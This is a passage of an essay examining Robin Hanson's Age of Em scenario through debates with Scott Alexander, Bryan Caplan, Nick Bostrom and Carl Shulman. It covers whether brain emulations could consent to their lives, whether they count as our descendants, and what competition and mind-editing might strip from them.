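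Hanson's ems do have one escape, which is to run more slowly, since running at half the speed costs half as much. In an example from the Slate Star Codex review, an em needs $100 a year to run at human speed and has saved $10. At a thousandth of that speed it needs only ten cents a year, which 1 per cent interest on its savings would cover. It could live like this indefinitely, experiencing about a week every twenty years, as long as the data centre survived.

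If ems could retire this way, it would be wrong to say that they had to work or die. But an em on subsistence wages may struggle to save even $10. Alexander mentions an arrangement in which thousands of copies pool their savings. At retirement, one copy, chosen by lot, retires comfortably, and all the others disappear.

Caplan thinks uploaded minds would be more likely to be treated cruelly because they couldn't leave. He says employers today rarely motivate people with pain because their workers would quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit and quickly built him a bomb under threat of execution. Hanson answers that most people in history weren't slaves, even when competition was strong, and that research on motivation finds threats of pain useful only for the most routine physical work. Caplan objects that this research studied workers who were free to leave.

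He also argues that better information about what workers can do would make punishment more tempting. A slave owner who doesn't know how much a slave can do will set some quotas too high, and waste workers by punishing people who have done their best. An em's employer could run many copies of the same person on the same task, learn fairly exactly what that person can do, and target punishment better.

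Clans could offer some protection. A copy may be unable to leave a firm that tortures it, but its clan could refuse to supply that firm with more copies, and an employer who depends on a few exceptional people would have reason to take that threat seriously. This protection works only if clans can control who has copies of their members' minds. Hanson expects ems to dread the theft of such copies, partly because a stolen copy could end up destitute or tortured.

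### Editing minds

Hanson thinks that pressures such as conformity, religion and alcohol made people behave like farmers. These pressures all worked on a brain that nobody could alter directly. Ems would run on software, and Hanson expects them to "tweak" it, for example to turn off sexual desire while they work.

Alexander thinks tweaks would go much further. Stimulants already help people concentrate, but they can damage the body and cause addiction. An em has no body to damage, and its owner could restore a saved copy if something went wrong, so firms would have a strong incentive to keep workers permanently stimulated. He also worries about control over the parts of the brain that produce pleasure and motivation. A boss with that control could make an em want only to finish the task in front of it.

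In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that Alexander underrates how well the human mind already works. People who take breaks are more productive, and this doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated they are. A wandering mind notices problems and opportunities that a narrowly focused one would miss, and love and sex help people form useful relationships. He expects competition to repair and reuse these features instead of discarding them.

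This reply works well for the early em era, when engineers could copy a brain but hardly understood it. It is less reassuring about later periods, because engineers could test a change on thousands of identical copies and keep whatever raised output. A commenter on Hanson's reply imagines a modified em that does the same work with 10 per cent less processing power. Its developers could take 5 per cent of its wages as a licence fee, and everyone who used it would still save money. Firms would have a reason to adopt every such change, even if each one were small.

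Editing also removes a safeguard that past societies had. A priest could tell peasants that they were content, but some still complained, which was evidence that something was wrong. If an employer could edit the discontent away, the em's satisfaction wouldn't show that all was well. Bernard Williams's test wouldn't help either, since someone who can produce a belief directly could also change how the em reacts to learning where it came from.

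### Fewer winners

Hanson himself identifies one way the em transition would break with the past. He thinks each great change shared its gains more widely than the one before. When modern humans spread, all their close relatives died out, and even the Neanderthals left only a few per cent of our DNA. When farming spread, more foragers joined the farmers and had children with them. Industry began in England, but much of its benefit soon reached nearby countries and eventually the rest of the world.

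Ems would reverse this trend. Hanson expects most humans to become richer, but the descendants of a tiny fraction would dominate the new society, and everyone else would have far less influence than before. Almost nobody's great-grandchildren could join one of the thousand leading clans, whereas a Breton peasant's could become French lawyers.

Even the material gains might be uneven. Humans as a group would start out owning everything, including the first ems, but each person would have to live on her own savings. Someone with no land, shares or pension would lose her wages and have nothing to invest. A government could tax the em economy to support her, and at such growth rates even a small tax would raise a lot, but nothing in the scenario ensures that a government would do this.

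### Who would have agreed?

The four kinds of approval apply very differently to the person whom engineers scan, to the copies, and to the humans whom nobody copies.

| | The scanned original | The copy | Humans whom nobody copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior consent | Possible, if she knows what her copies will face | Remembers giving it | Possible, if anyone asks them |
| Willing adoption | Can refuse the scan, but may keep her old values anyway | Doubtful without a way to leave | Can keep their old values |
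| Later approval | None if the scan kills her | Very likely, because firms choose for it | Possible, but uncertain |
| Reflective approval | Varies from person to person | Starts from the original's values, unless someone edits them | Unknown |

A person whose brain is scanned could come closer to giving prior consent than anyone in the history of farming or industry. She could read Hanson's book, study the contracts and question earlier copies of other people. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes detailed brain mapping as a destructive process that researchers carry out after death. She would have to take the decision seriously, because she would not be alive to approve of the result unless someone invents a method she could survive.

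However, her consent covers only herself and perhaps her copies. A thousand volunteers can't consent for eight billion people, and premise 3 requires the acceptance of everyone else, since they would still hold the old values. Given how Hanson thinks people would have voted on past changes, he has little reason to expect them to vote for this one.

Humans who are never copied might still come to like the em economy because it made them rich. But they would be approving of their investments, not of em values, just as a shareholder can enjoy her dividends without wanting to work in the factory.

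Copies would probably approve of their lives, but their approval would be even weaker evidence than later approval usually is. In one of Alexander's examples, an em spends every day on holiday, and each morning a firm makes a thousand copies of it that work for 24 hours and then end. All thousand workers remember a life of leisure and feel cheerful about it. Yet a thousand of every 1,001 days that these ems live are working days. If someone asked them whether life was good, they would answer from memories that leave out almost all the work.

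### Is a remembered agreement consent?

A spur that remembers agreeing to its task seems to have consented in the ordinary way. If a patient agrees to an operation on Monday, her surgeon treats her as the same person on Tuesday, and her consent still holds. The spur has the same values as the em that agreed, and only a few minutes separate them.

One difference is that a patient can change her mind on the way to the operating theatre. A spur might discover after three hours that it misjudged how this would feel and very much wants to go on living. If it has no money and no right to continue, it cannot back out of its earlier agreement. Its consent would be more convincing if the clan gave every spur the option of slow retirement, which Hanson says some would have.

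This agreement is also lopsided, unlike consent to an operation. The em who splits expects to carry on with her evening, while a copy who also remembers agreeing does the work and ends. She could decide fairly if she thought she had an equal chance of waking up as the copy or carrying on. With three spurs, she should then expect a three-in-four chance of being one that ends.

Even if both problems have a solution and each spur really does consent, this wouldn't show that the change in values was acceptable to people in general. Suppose 99 people in a hundred would refuse to live as short-lived copies, and firms copy the hundredth person a million times. Almost every mind in the economy would then accept such a life, although none of the 99 had changed their view. Alexander similarly complains that an em economy could ignore the moral horror of the great majority by using the 1 per cent who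 don't share it.

Monasteries also recruit people who agree to an unusual life, and there is nothing wrong with that. But even if every monk approved of celibacy, that wouldn't show that celibacy suits everyone. Monks also don't come to outnumber everyone else a thousand to one within a few months, as uploaded minds could.

Copying also allows selection within a single person. Suppose an em would agree to a dull and final task only one time in twenty, when she was in the right mood. An employer with a saved copy of her could keep asking, in slightly different words, until one version said yes, and then make a million copies of that version. Each would correctly remember agreeing, with no memory of the refusals. Courts could forbid this, but they would have nothing similar in the past to learn from.

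### Are ems our descendants?

Caplan rejects the premise that uploaded minds are our descendants. To him, and he believes to almost everyone else, "my 'descendants' are the biological humans". He complains that Hanson hardly discusses these humans, who would become extremely rich almost overnight. Caplan wants to know how happy they would be, how many children they would have and what would become of their religion. Hanson replied that very little happens to biological humans during the em era, so a book that gave them half the space would be very short.

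On Econlib, Caplan says this neglect makes sense only if ems are conscious, and he doesn't think they would be. Hanson commented there that Caplan seems to give moral value only to creatures made largely of oxygen, whose atoms have eight protons, and called this a "bizarrely numerological moral theory". The joke is a fair objection to judging minds by their materials alone, but it doesn't prove that a computer model of a brain has experiences. Caplan could hold that living tissue does something a model leaves out.

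Zanichelli and colleagues contrast an emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The language model could imitate her style, but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary. An emulation, as they define it, would have to reproduce the processes inside her brain, including her memories. This gives some reason to think that it would share whatever experiences those processes produce. But they deliberately leave consciousness aside, and no experiment on flies is likely to settle whether an emulation would share her experiences.

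Even if ems are conscious, most of us would have no descendants among them. With a thousand clans among eight billion people, about one person in eight million would have a clan. The rest would be like a Danish forager looking at the farmers' children, except that they would also have children of their own. Hanson can answer that everyone on the losing side would still share a species and a culture with the winners. That connection is real but weaker than parenthood, and people don't usually feel obliged to give way to their neighbours' children.

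The biological descendants Caplan discusses would also probably move in the opposite direction from the ems. If Hanson is right that wealth brings people back to forager values, then humans living on enormous investments should become even more relaxed about sex, work and authority. The same transition would then produce hard-working, religious ems and idle, liberal humans. The precedent of industry might help us accept the humans, but it would be little help in accepting the ems.

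### What competition could remove

Alexander places the em economy between today's economy and one without people. Today, companies make batteries so that a mother can drive her child to football. In an economy without people, automated banks would lend to automated companies that mine ore to build more mines. That economy would keep growing, but nobody would benefit from it. He thinks ems would be an early step toward it, because competition would strip them of whatever didn't help them work.

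He accepts that he can't easily argue against a world of contented workers on utilitarian grounds, which count only how happy people are. He also accepts that his own world would have horrified his ancestors. But he thinks people may still defend values they admit are "provincial and arbitrary".

Hanson explains Alexander's reaction as a forager's preference for leisure over work. He points out that Alexander has a demanding job as a psychiatrist, writes a great deal in his spare time, and is the kind of person others would want to copy in an em economy. On this view, someone who admires hard-working people today should be able to find value in hard-working ems.

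This doesn't quite answer Alexander's complaint, which was less about people who love their work than about minds that had lost the ability to think about anything else. Having inherited his preference from foragers is also no reason for him to give it up.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had raised a similar worry in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He suggested that humour, music, dancing and conversation may have evolved partly as ways to show off, and that they would disappear if uploads found more efficient ways to prove their worth. Uploads might also stop being whole minds. A firm that could hire one module to plan and another to do arithmetic would not need a complete person who might get bored. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined this process ending in what he called a "Disneyland without children", a society of technological marvels that benefited nobody because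 nobody in it was conscious.

Carl Shulman argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that competition would favour groups of related ems willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups could cooperate very well, which he thought might help solve problems that require worldwide coordination. Their cooperation might also make it easier for them to override human values.

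Hanson's defence of existing human traits applies better to some than to others. Breaks, curiosity and office friendships plausibly help people work. But he shares Bostrom's view that art and music evolved largely for showing off, and he predicts that ems would show off less. His own account therefore gives little reason to expect some of what many people most value in human life to survive.

Hanson and Alexander agree on more than their exchange suggests. In the Overcoming Bias post *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson quotes Alexander agreeing that we live in a "dream time", when people are unusually safe from having to sacrifice what they value to compete. Hanson thinks non-economists are too afraid of what comes after it. But he says he offers no long-term assurances, and in the book he accepts that behaviour that spreads well can be bad for life as a whole.

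Competition among foragers and farmers could be brutal, but it could only select among whole human beings. A chief who thought laughter wasted time could not produce peasants without it, and any group that conquered its neighbours still had its own songs, jokes and love affairs. The owners of ems might be able to remove such things one at a time and keep the rest of the worker.
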